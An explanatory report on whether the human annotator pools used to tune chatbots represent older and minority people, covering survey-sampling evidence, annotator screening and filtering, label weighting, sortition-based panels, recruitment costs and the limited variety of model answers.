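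The method works better with more informative characteristics. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) applied it to the two large vaccine surveys and found that it could have detected the direction of their bias and given meaningful bounds on its size. *A simulation study of diagnostics for bias in non-probability samples* (Boonstra, Little and colleagues, 2019) found that a related index for averages predicted the true bias better than other diagnostics, even when the researchers assumed the wrong amount of selection on the outcome. For a labelling pool, the auditor would want characteristics that predict taste in answers, such as education or experience with chatbots, and a population record that includes them.

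Another option is to borrow the correlation in Meng's formula from an earlier study whose true result later became known. Chooi used the average correlation from a 2016 election survey to correct the 2024 edition's state estimates of Donald Trump's vote, which reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlation had stayed similar and the 2016 election had shown how people voted. Developers have no equivalent of an election result for preferences between chatbot answers, so they would have to create one by asking a random sample of the public to judge the same comparisons and persuading nearly everyone in it to answer.

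## Where the missing-at-random assumption fails

No developer appears to have published a direct comparison between its annotators' choices and those of a random sample of the public. The best evidence comes from surveys on the platforms where developers recruit, and from the rules developers use to choose and remove annotators.

### Joining a panel

In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two samples of American adults for the Sentience Institute. In late 2024 they put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other survey companies. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which applies demographic quotas. The resulting sample closely matched the adult population on age, with 37% aged 55 or over against 38% of adults, but only 8% of it was Hispanic, against 19% in the census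 figures.

The researchers then weighted the Prolific sample by age, sex and ethnicity, and the Ipsos sample by these and three other characteristics. Answers still differed significantly on 82% of the items. In samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points is statistically significant, so a significant difference can be small. The table gives the sizes of some of the differences.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
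|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 11% | 17% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Work with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Have at least a bachelor's degree | 51% | 39% |
| Have no religion | 36% | 22% |

The Prolific participants also had less moral concern for AI and felt less threatened by it. A developer collecting labels on answers about AI would therefore get different opinions from each source. The gap in experience may have narrowed since 2024 because many more people now use chatbots.

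The comparison doesn't show which sample is closer to the public, because the Ipsos respondents also came from commercial panels. They matched the census on education and income as well as age and ethnicity, which is some evidence that they were more representative. But they scored higher on all six of the researchers' indices, including both concern for AI and fear of it, which could happen if more of them tended to agree with any statement. However, they said yes less often when asked whether they owned or worked with AI, so this tendency is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

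Attitudes to AI may also affect who volunteers. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those who said they probably would averaged 3.63 on attitude to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who said they probably wouldn't. Education made no difference. These were only statements of intent, but comparing chatbot answers also involves working with AI, so people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. The likely joiners leaned further right than the others, whereas the Prolific sample was more liberal than the Ipsos one, so an auditor can't assume that every panel leans the same way.

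### Older people who work online

Older people who take paid work online may be unusually healthy, educated or comfortable with computers. *How Do Older Adults Recruited Using MTurk Differ* (2021) compares older Mechanical Turk workers with participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a national probability sample of older Americans. The two groups differed substantially on measures of health and cognition, most on verbal fluency and analogical reasoning. Either skill might affect how someone judges two long written answers.

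*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers tested at least 200 people on each of six recruitment platforms, including Prolific and Mechanical Turk. On every platform, older participants had larger vocabularies, slower processing speeds and more conservative politics than younger ones, as expected from earlier research. However, participants from crowdsourcing sites generally did better on the cognitive tests than those from survey panels. The researchers suggest that older people who volunteer on such sites may come from a wealthier or more able part of the population.

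A platform can reproduce the difference between age groups while getting every group's average wrong. If crowdworkers of all ages scored ten points above other people their age, the gap between old and young would be correct, but each group's average would be ten points too high, and weighting by age would not correct the error.

### Benchmarks for young and Hispanic adults

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) reports on the accuracy of six online samples, with 29,937 American adults in total. Three came from panels that recruit people at randomly chosen addresses, and three came from companies that accept volunteers. All three volunteer samples used quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way. It then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys,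 on matters such as health, work and housing. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the volunteer samples and 2.6 for the address-recruited samples.

Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports errors by group for the 25 benchmarks with figures for each group.

| Group | Average error, volunteer samples | Average error, randomly recruited panels |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
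| Aged 30 to 64 | 7.5 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| White | 5.8 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Black | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

People over 65, who are scarce in labelling pools, gave the most accurate results of any group in the volunteer samples. This is good evidence that older volunteers can be typical of their age group in matters such as housing and health. It is weaker evidence that their preferences among chatbot answers are typical, because no benchmark covered those preferences.

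The large errors among young and Hispanic respondents probably come from false answers rather than from unusual people volunteering. About 0.1% of American adults receive three or four of the benefits Pew asked about, but 6% to 9% of the volunteer samples claimed to, and the share was 16% to 19% among those listed as Hispanic. Pew concludes that many of these respondents were answering yes to everything, perhaps to qualify for paid surveys, and had probably misstated their age or ethnicity too. Few claimed to be over 65, possibly because they would have had to scroll further down the list of birth years.

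In a labelling pool, such people would supply "Hispanic" preferences without being Hispanic. If one in six annotators listed as Hispanic clicked at random, a true 70% preference for an answer would appear as about 67%. Bots are a further problem: the pollster Gary Langer cites two estimates from 2026 that put AI-generated responses on Prolific at 4.4% and 6% (Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*). Langer also reports that YouGov apologised for two surveys that had suggested a rise in churchgoing among young British adults. YouGov later found fraudulent respondents concentrated in the groups the research had emphasised.

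Demographic quotas seem to make a sample's attitudes more representative, but they can lower the quality of answers. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), Stagnaro and colleagues compared nine sources of volunteers, with 13,053 participants in total. Sources with demographic quotas were more representative on several non-demographic measures, but they often did worse on measures such as attention, effort and honesty.

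### Screening for agreement

Developers often choose annotators by their opinions, which pollsters try to avoid doing with respondents. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as standard screening criteria. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers screened applicants for InstructGPT by measuring how closely the applicants' rankings of model answers matched their own. They also compared judgements of which texts were sensitive and scored sample answers that the applicants wrote.

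Screening of this kind breaks the missing-at-random assumption by design, because an applicant's chance of entering the pool depends on the preferences the developer then records. Suppose applicants must agree with the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons to pass. Those who share the researchers' taste agree with them 80% of the time, and the others 65% of the time. About 80% of the first group would pass, but only 25% of the second. If applicants over 65 were evenly split between the two groups, 77% of those hired would share the researchers' taste. All of them would be over 65, so an audit of ages would not detect the skew.

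OpenAI checked whether its screened annotators were unusual by hiring other people from the same vendors without the screening test. These annotators also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. This result is reassuring for answers that differ greatly in quality, but it is much weaker evidence about close comparisons, where a small difference in taste can decide which answer an annotator prefers.

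The benefit of strict screening is also uncertain. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On a task like that, a 75% pass mark could reject some of the researchers. The paper also reports that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help.

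### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers can also change a pool's preferences after hiring. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of answering various requests on a scale up to 100. The paper groups the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, it divides the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, and it counts a high ratio as inconsistency.

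The more consistent half of the annotators rated the requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and recorded whether most of the five rated a request above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped this majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half voted. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would then flip 17 verdicts, or about 11%. According to the abstract, filtering also shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. The average for everyone lies midway between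 them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points. Removing half the annotators is also much more drastic than removing a few careless ones.

Some of the inconsistency is clearly noise. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, someone rated one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and another at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference.

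But the filter used a different measure, variation within a theme, which need not mean that an annotator contradicted themselves. An annotator might rate a question about recognising signs of self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 because the two requests differ in danger. Another might give 90 to anything that mentions self-harm and look consistent. The filter could therefore keep annotators who react to the topic and remove those who read the request carefully, which may partly explain why the consistent annotators were stricter.

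A demographic audit would probably miss the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, age, ethnicity, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering would leave the pool's mix of ages and ethnicities roughly unchanged while making its verdicts stricter. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency isn't confined to particular groups. People of the same age and ethnicity can still have different chances of staying in the pool, depending on how they judge harm.

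Before removing annotators, a developer can check whether their ratings reflect random noise or real opinions. Annotators who click at random will tend to rate dangerous requests too low and harmless ones too high, while those who are more tolerant will rate both lower. The developer can also ask annotators to rate a few requests again a week later, since real opinions should mostly stay the same.

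Attention checks carry less risk because the right response doesn't depend on taste, but they can still remove many people. In *Online panels in social science research*, 94.1% of Mechanical Turk participants passed a four-question screener, compared with 68.3% of participants from Prime Panels. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two checks early in a study improved answer quality without making the sample less representative. That result may not extend to complicated labelling tools, such as the one older annotators struggled with in Meta's project.

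The work itself might also make annotators less typical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing labelling could change which answers people prefer. If so, annotators working under the same conditions might all shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove the effect. This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data on it yet. A vendor could test it by giving annotators the same comparisons in their first week and again after several months.

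### When panel members resemble the public

People on panels are typical in some respects. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, put 30 of Pew's questions about privacy and security to 800 Americans recruited through Prolific's representative-sample option. They compared the answers with those of 4,272 people on Pew's probability-based panel, measuring the share of answers that would have to change for the two samples to match.

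| Type of question | Average difference between Prolific and Pew |
|---|---|
| Perceptions, such as trust in companies | 5% |
| Beliefs about people's rights | 7% |
| Past experiences | 7% |
| Behaviour, mostly social media use | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 23% |

Prolific members were very similar to the public on opinion questions, which are the closest of these question types to preference labels. Black and Asian participants matched Black and Asian people on Pew's panel almost as well as the whole sample matched the whole panel, although the sample included only about 100 Black and 56 Asian participants. The match was worse for people over 50, mainly because those on Prolific knew more about technology and used it more. On factual questions, the Prolific and Pew results differed by 28% for people over 50 and 15% for those aged 18 to 29. The Pew survey dates from 2019 and the Prolific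 one from 2022, but Pew surveys found little change in social media use between 2019 and 2021.

Knowledge can affect preferences too. An older person who already knows how to clear cookies may like a one-line answer, while others of the same age may want every step explained. So the good match on opinions about privacy doesn't guarantee a good match on the style of technical help.

Another defence of the assumption comes from survey experiments, which measure how a change in wording or information affects people's answers. Druckman, Freese and colleagues compared experiments on convenience samples with experiments on population-based samples and found that many of the effects were similar. A preference label resembles an experiment in one way: each person sees both answers, so a habit of rating generously would raise both scores and cancel out. But a liking for chatty answers would not cancel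 out, and it may be more common among labellers than among the public.

Recording more about each annotator, such as education, internet use and politics, can make the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends collecting such details from the annotators and finding matching figures in a census or high-quality survey.

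Suppose 80% of annotators over 65 use a chatbot every week, compared with 20% of all people over 65. Among these annotators, weekly users choose a chatty answer 60% of the time and the rest choose it 45% of the time. Together they choose it 57% of the time, but if only 20% of them were weekly users, they would choose it 48% of the time. An auditor who had only age and ethnicity on record would miss this nine-point error, which changes the answer the older group prefers. The 48% figure still assumes that annotators who rarely use chatbots resemble other older people who rarely use them.

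Adjusting for more characteristics doesn't always help. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between their Prolific and Ipsos samples came from differences in characteristics including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences explained 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI. On the tendency to see AI as having a mind, the Prolific sample scored 5.0 points lower than the Ipsos sample, and adjusting for the recorded differences would have widened the gap to about 7.2 points. The samples must also have differed in something the researchers had not measured, and a developer could face the same problem even after recording many details about its annotators.

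### Testing the assumption on a pool

A developer can begin by asking its annotators questions whose population answers are known, such as questions about education, internet use or living alone, worded as they were in an official or other high-quality survey. The auditor then compares older annotators with older people in general, and does the same for each ethnic group large enough to analyse. Estimates for small groups are imprecise; with 30 annotators over 65, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

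One benchmark is not enough, because a sample can match the population on one question and miss on others. In Pew's test, two of the three volunteer samples came within a point of the true turnout in the 2020 election, while all three randomly recruited panels overstated it by 8 or 9 points. On most other questions, the volunteer samples were less accurate than the panels. The auditor should also check whether a benchmark predicts the labels, since having too many annotators who live alone matters only if they choose different answers from other annotators. Even annotators who match the population on every benchmark may differ from it in some way that none of the questions covered.

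A developer can easily test the effect of screening because it already has the rejected applicants' answers. It can compare their choices with those of successful applicants of the same age and ethnicity. To test the effect of later dropout, it can survey people's attitudes before the task and check whether those who finish differ from those who don't. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) collected its data in this order, surveying Prolific members about their attitudes to AI and inviting them to an annotation task a week later. It aimed for 3,200 people, and 2,784 completed the task.

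Varying the pay can give a hint about people who are reluctant to join. In the study of older Mechanical Turk workers, recruitment at the lowest rate took between 138 and 485 hours longer. A developer could recruit some older annotators at its usual rate, then raise the rate and recruit more. If the later recruits choose differently from the earlier ones, people who never join may differ too, though not necessarily in the same direction.

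The best test is to ask a small probability sample to judge the same pairs of answers on the same interface. The developer can draw this sample from an existing probability-based online panel. Such panels recruit people by random sampling and keep them for later surveys, and many official and academic surveys now use them, as Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026) explain in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*. To cover older people, the panel should include those who are not online. Pew gives its offline members tablets so they can take part.

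The size of the labelling pool may limit this test more than the cost of the random sample. In the earlier worked example, 58% of older annotators chose answer A, compared with 40% of older people in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 18-point gap on a single pair of answers, the test would need about 120 people in each group. A pool of 1,000 in that example has only 30 older annotators, enough to detect only gaps of about 25 points or more, even with an unlimited random sample.

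Asking each person to judge many pairs helps. The auditor might choose 50 pairs that each contain a plain answer and a chatty one, and calculate how often each person picks the plain answer. If that rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between people, 30 older annotators and 120 older people from the random sample would be enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. The developer could also recruit extra older annotators for the test through its usual channels.

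Random samples also lose people, because anyone invited can ignore the invitation. Pew attributes its panels' error in measuring turnout to having too many politically and socially engaged members. If older people who dislike chatbots refuse both the labelling job and the survey, the annotators and survey respondents could agree closely while both misrepresent the population.

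## Correcting an unrepresentative pool

A developer who finds too few older or minority annotators can give their labels more weight, train on a more balanced selection of annotators, or recruit more of them. Weighting and selection reuse existing labels, so they cost little but add no new opinions to the data.

### Weighting the labels

Post-stratification sorts annotators into groups, such as combinations of age and ethnicity, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

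weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

The weight is 1 divided by the coverage ratio. For Sparrow's annotators over 65, it would be 23.4 / 3, or 7.8.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) applies these weights by copying labels. The researchers tested the method on simulated annotators who judged whether tweets were offensive. Half of the simulated population, type A, was less likely to call a tweet offensive than the other half, type B. The unbalanced dataset had too few labels from type B.

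| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per tweet before correction | 6 | 3 |
| Share of labels | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of population | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weight × 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Labels per tweet after correction | 6 | 6 |

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the researchers could multiply both by 4/3 to get whole numbers. They then kept type A's labels as they were and added one copy of each type B label.

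The simulation used 3,000 real tweets, each with 12 real judgements. If half of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, a shift of 20 percentage points would make type A do so 30% of the time and type B 70%. The researchers varied the shift from 5 to 30 points. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on balanced, unbalanced and corrected labels. To measure calibration, they compared the model's predicted probability for each tweet with the share of real annotators who had called it offensive.

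Training on unbalanced labels worsened calibration, and the effect was larger when the two types differed more. Copying type B's labels restored calibration to about the level reached with balanced data. But F1, a common accuracy score for yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the datasets. If a model's estimate rises from 60% to 70%, its yes-or-no prediction stays the same, so F1 doesn't change.

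Calibration is the more relevant measure for RLHF, because tuning depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. In the coffee and tea example, coffee won most comparisons in both pools, but the tuned model suggested coffee 88% of the time with the balanced pool and over 99.9% of the time with the pool dominated by group A.

The results for hate speech were weaker. Copying labels improved neither calibration nor F1, and for shifts of 10 to 20 points the model trained on balanced labels had the worst calibration of all. The researchers suggest that hate speech was too rare, at about 17% of labels, for the correction to have a visible effect. Their benchmark may also have contributed. Suppose no real annotator called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points. The rate for type A annotators cannot go below zero, while type B annotators call the tweet hateful 20% of the time,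 so the true rate in the simulated population is 10%. The benchmark is still zero, so a model that learns the true rate scores worse. This problem does not arise for ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of the real annotators had flagged, and on those the corrected data showed signs of improving both measures.

The simulation was favourable to weighting because an annotator's type was the only systematic source of disagreement, and the researchers knew everyone's type. They note that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for it are related to the labels. Both types also labelled every tweet, whereas in many preference datasets only one person judges each comparison. In those datasets, copying older annotators' labels would also repeat their prompts. Applying the weights directly in the training calculation avoids the copies but still gives those few prompts extra influence.

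Post-stratification requires population figures for every combination of characteristics. If a developer has only separate totals for age and ethnicity, it can use raking, which Sarig and colleagues describe as post-stratification on one characteristic at a time. The procedure adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the ethnicity totals, and repeats until both match, but combinations of age and ethnicity may still not match. Raking would change nothing in the earlier invented pool, which matched the census on age and on ethnicity but had no older minority annotators.

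### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Suppose 30 of 1,000 annotators are over 65, but that age group makes up 25% of the population. Each older annotator gets a weight of 8.33 and each younger one 0.77. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,663, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,663, or about 375. Capping large weights, which Sarig and colleagues call trimming, preserves more precision but corrects less of the imbalance.

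| Weighting | Older people's share of the total weight | Effective number of annotators | Margin of error for a 50% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| Weights capped at 4 | 14% | 714 | 3.7 points |
| Full | 25% | 375 | 5.1 points |

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to people's preferences, so these figures are approximate. Whether weighting is worth the loss of precision depends on the missing-at-random assumption. In the earlier two-scenario example, weighting a pool of 1,000 would cut the typical error from about 4.7 points to 2.5 if the older annotators were representative of older people, but would leave it at about 5.2 if they were unusual.

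Other weights used in training can work against the demographic correction. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree and less to controversial ones. That makes sense when disagreement comes from carelessness. But if older and younger people reliably prefer different answers, the method reduces the influence of the comparisons that the demographic weights were meant to correct.

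### Groups with no annotators

The weighting formula fails for a group with no annotators, because it would divide by zero. The developer can merge the group with a neighbouring one, for example by letting older white annotators stand for all older people. The developer can also use multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates each group's preference from the patterns in the other groups and then weights the estimates by population share. *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling social-media users with AI models, uses this approach to estimate answers for quotas it could not fill.

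For example, suppose 50% of younger white annotators, 60% of older white annotators and 40% of younger minority annotators prefer a plain answer. A model that adds the separate effects of age and ethnicity (on the log-odds scale) will predict that 50% of older minority people prefer it. If the true figure is 70%, the estimate for that group is 20 points too low. Because older minority people make up only 1.5% of adults in England and Wales, the overall average would be wrong by 0.3 points, and a developer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

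Developers can also use AI models to stand in for the missing people. They give a model a description, or persona, such as a 70-year-old Black woman with a degree, and ask which answer she would prefer. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared real survey respondents with synthetic ones that had matching personas. The personas explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in answers from Google's Gemini and 73% in those from GPT-5-mini. Real people who share an age, ethnicity and education disagree much more than the models' versions of them do. Synthetic respondents are therefore a poor guide to the range of opinions within a group, though their averages may still be accurate.

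Statistical estimates may also be more accurate. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison on small samples. Partial pooling, which multilevel regression uses, draws the estimates for small groups towards the pattern in the rest of the data. It was more accurate than synthetic respondents' answers used directly as estimates, but not more accurate than a statistical model that used those answers as an extra input.

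*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives a more favourable result for AI predictions. The researchers used language models to fill in people's missing choices between policy proposals. With real choices from a random 5% of participants, adding the predictions raised the fit to everyone's overall preferences from an R² of about 30% to about 75%. With a random 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. However, random samples include people from every large group, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can predict the preferences of people a sample systematically leaves out.

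### Choosing annotators by lot

Citizens' assemblies use a lottery with quotas, called sortition, to turn a list of volunteers into a group that resembles the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this method to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share to differ from its target by about 10% of that target (18% to 22% of places for a group that makes up 20% of adults). The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

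Many panels of 145 people would have met the quotas, so the researchers used an algorithm that assigns each possible panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. People who are alike on all seven characteristics get the same chance.

The researchers used this lottery in two training schemes. In the "hard panel", they drew one panel and discarded everyone else's labels. In the "soft panel", they kept all the labels and weighted each person by their chance of selection. Both schemes gave each person's comparisons a fixed total weight, so someone who made 100 comparisons had no more influence than an equally weighted person who made ten.

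They then tuned Llama models of one to eight billion parameters by direct preference optimization. They evaluated the models using the 75 principles from the experiment in which about 1,000 American adults wrote rules for a chatbot. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model. Ranking first of five earns 4 points and ranking last earns none. The passes are calculated from the number of training steps.

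| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US representative sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All participants, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard-panel model beat the model trained on all participants in 61.8% of rankings, while the soft-panel model beat it in only 52.0%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative training data bring a model closer to the values of a representative public.

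The panel's demographic makeup probably doesn't explain most of the hard panel's lead, because Sana and colleagues prove that the two training objectives are equal on average. Someone with a 20% chance of selection would be on one hard panel in five, so over many draws that person would have a fifth of the influence of a permanent member. The soft panel gives the person this same fraction every time. Something else must explain why the hard panel did so much better, such as a lucky draw or the effects of training repeatedly on a small dataset.

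Repetition may explain the high scores in the table, because the two highest-scoring models were also trained on each comparison the most times. Sana and colleagues partly checked this by shortening the training of both models until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the others. The order stayed the same, though the gaps shrank, and the hard-panel model was still trained on each comparison about 13 times on average. A clearer test would add a model trained on data from 145 people drawn without quotas.

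The researchers also trained on only one draw of the panel. Their 95% interval for the hard panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, comes from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so it doesn't account for chance in who was selected for the panel. Training on ten separately drawn panels would show how much the result depends on that selection. Even the soft panel's small lead may not be entirely due to demographics, since the comparison model gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

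### An American panel with few Americans

Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part in PRISM from the United States; 27 were in the United Kingdom and 62 were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues accepted this as a compromise because restricting the lottery to Americans would have left too few people to choose from.

The panel can represent American adults only if preferences don't depend on country among people who match on the quota characteristics. This is a demanding form of the missing-at-random assumption. A Black participant in South Africa could fill a place meant to represent Black Americans, although the two groups differ in history, politics and everyday English. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so they don't guarantee that the panel includes any older Black members.

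PRISM's US sample provides a rough check. Training on its preferences led to lower scores on principles written by Americans than training on those of the mostly foreign panel. Nationality may matter little for those principles, many of which may be widely shared, or the scores may mainly reflect something other than whose preferences the models learned. The evaluation also cannot show whether older or minority users got answers they liked better, because the only judge was an AI model.

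A later proposal, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), would let developers change the panel without repeating all the training. It fits a small set of shared reward functions and represents each annotator as a personal mixture of them. The developer can then assemble a jury from these individual reward models and change its members as needed. The jurors still come from the original annotators, so a group with no annotators in the pool cannot be represented on the jury.

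### Recruiting the missing people

Recruitment can add preferences that the pool lacks, and a few well-chosen annotators can help more than a large general expansion. The table starts from the pool with 30 older annotators and 970 younger ones and uses weighting to raise older people's share to 25% in each case. For illustration, everyone works ten hours at $50 an hour, a rate within the range that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports for Meta's annotators.

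| Additional annotators | Effective number after weighting | Additional pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | $0 |
| 1,000 younger people | 422 | $500,000 |
| 30 older people | 617 | $15,000 |
| 70 older people | 830 | $35,000 |
| 293 older people | 1,293 | $146,500 |

With 293 more older annotators, the pool would match the population and need no weighting. But the first 30 add the most precision per person, so a developer on a small budget could recruit some older people and use weighting to correct for the remaining shortage. These figures leave out the cost of finding and supporting the new annotators, which can be substantial. They also measure only precision, and more precision helps little if the new recruits are as unusual as the older annotators already in the pool.

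The choice of recruitment method therefore depends on why people are missing.

| Method | Main costs | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas on an existing panel | Waiting for scarce groups; checking for false profiles | Each group's share of the pool | Differences between panel members and other people in the same group |
| Targeted recruitment | Outreach, extra rounds, technical help | A shortage caused by poor reach, screening rules or a difficult tool | Self-selection among the people who respond |
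| Probability sample | Random invitations, reminders, devices for people who are offline | Self-selection in joining a platform | Refusal by people who were invited |

Quotas are usually the easiest to set up, because the platform already has its members' details. They work best when the platform has enough older members and those members resemble other older people. If those members differ from other older people, filling a quota only makes the pool look representative.

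Targeted recruitment can work better when it removes the obstacle that kept people out, such as the labelling tool that Meta's older annotators struggled with. That project also required annotators in every country to read instructions and write explanations in English so that managers could check their work. The researchers think this made it harder to recruit people with less education in some countries. Dropping an unnecessary degree requirement costs almost nothing, and translating instructions would be a one-time expense, but the cost of staff to guide people through an awkward tool rises with each annotator.

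Even after Meta's second round of recruitment, the researchers had to discard data to get balanced subsets. They used the same selection algorithm as Sana and colleagues. In France, they kept 225 of 505 annotators, which raised the share aged 55 or over from 8% to 17%. Across the five countries, the subsets left out almost two-fifths of the annotators. A developer who sets aside part of the budget for a later round can avoid some of this waste by no longer hiring from groups that are already full.

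A probability sample is the only one of these methods that reaches people who would never sign up for a labelling platform. It is too expensive for millions of routine comparisons, but a developer could reserve it for questions on which groups are likely to disagree. The sample could also serve as what Sarig and colleagues call a reference survey. It would show, for example, how many older people use chatbots, and the developer could weight its ordinary annotators by chatbot use as well as age.

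### When all the answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can choose only among the answers it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested whether chatbots offer enough variety for people to express their preferences. It used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones, and the second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

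Participants in the project's YouGov survey saw everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, each with four possible answers. For most prompts, the researchers chose two answers from opposite ends of one dimension and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Participants' choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that included only 41% of people's scores.

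The 41% figure describes the values people favoured when they did not choose the default Llama answer. The researchers excluded every case in which a participant chose the default, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. They did this because the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, so including it would have offered people two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. The figure is therefore good evidence that a range of answers was missing, but poor evidence that most people disliked the models' usual answers.

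The researchers next tested whether this lack of variety affects training. They produced three sets of candidate answers to the PRISM prompts. One set came from repeated requests to a single Llama model, and another was PRISM's original answers from 21 models. For the third, they asked the Llama model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. On average across the models they tested on the survey prompts, asking for answers this way raised the chance that a set of four included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. For survival values, the chance rose from 30% to 53%.

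A GPT-4o judge then labelled each set according to one chosen value. The researchers tuned models on the labels, and the same judge compared the tuned models with the originals. A win rate of 50% means tuning had no effect. The table shows the results for the smaller of two Llama models after direct preference optimization.

| Value to be learned | One model, repeated answers | 21 models | One model, deliberately varied answers |
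|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The judge applied the same value throughout, so it acted like a pool in which everyone agreed. Even so, tuning on the ordinary answers barely moved the model towards traditional values. The 21-model results show that models could learn from such answers, but only weakly. The gain from varied answers was smaller in some other tests; with the larger Llama model, the win rate for secular-rational values rose only to 64%. No people supplied labels in this experiment, so the size of the benefit with human annotators is unknown.

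Adding older people to an annotator pool may change little if the model never offers an answer they particularly want. Someone who would like religious comfort after a death, but sees two secular replies, has to choose on some other ground, such as length, and the label then records that preference instead. A developer can avoid this by asking the model for varied answers before paying for more annotators. The instruction used in the experiment was only two sentences long.

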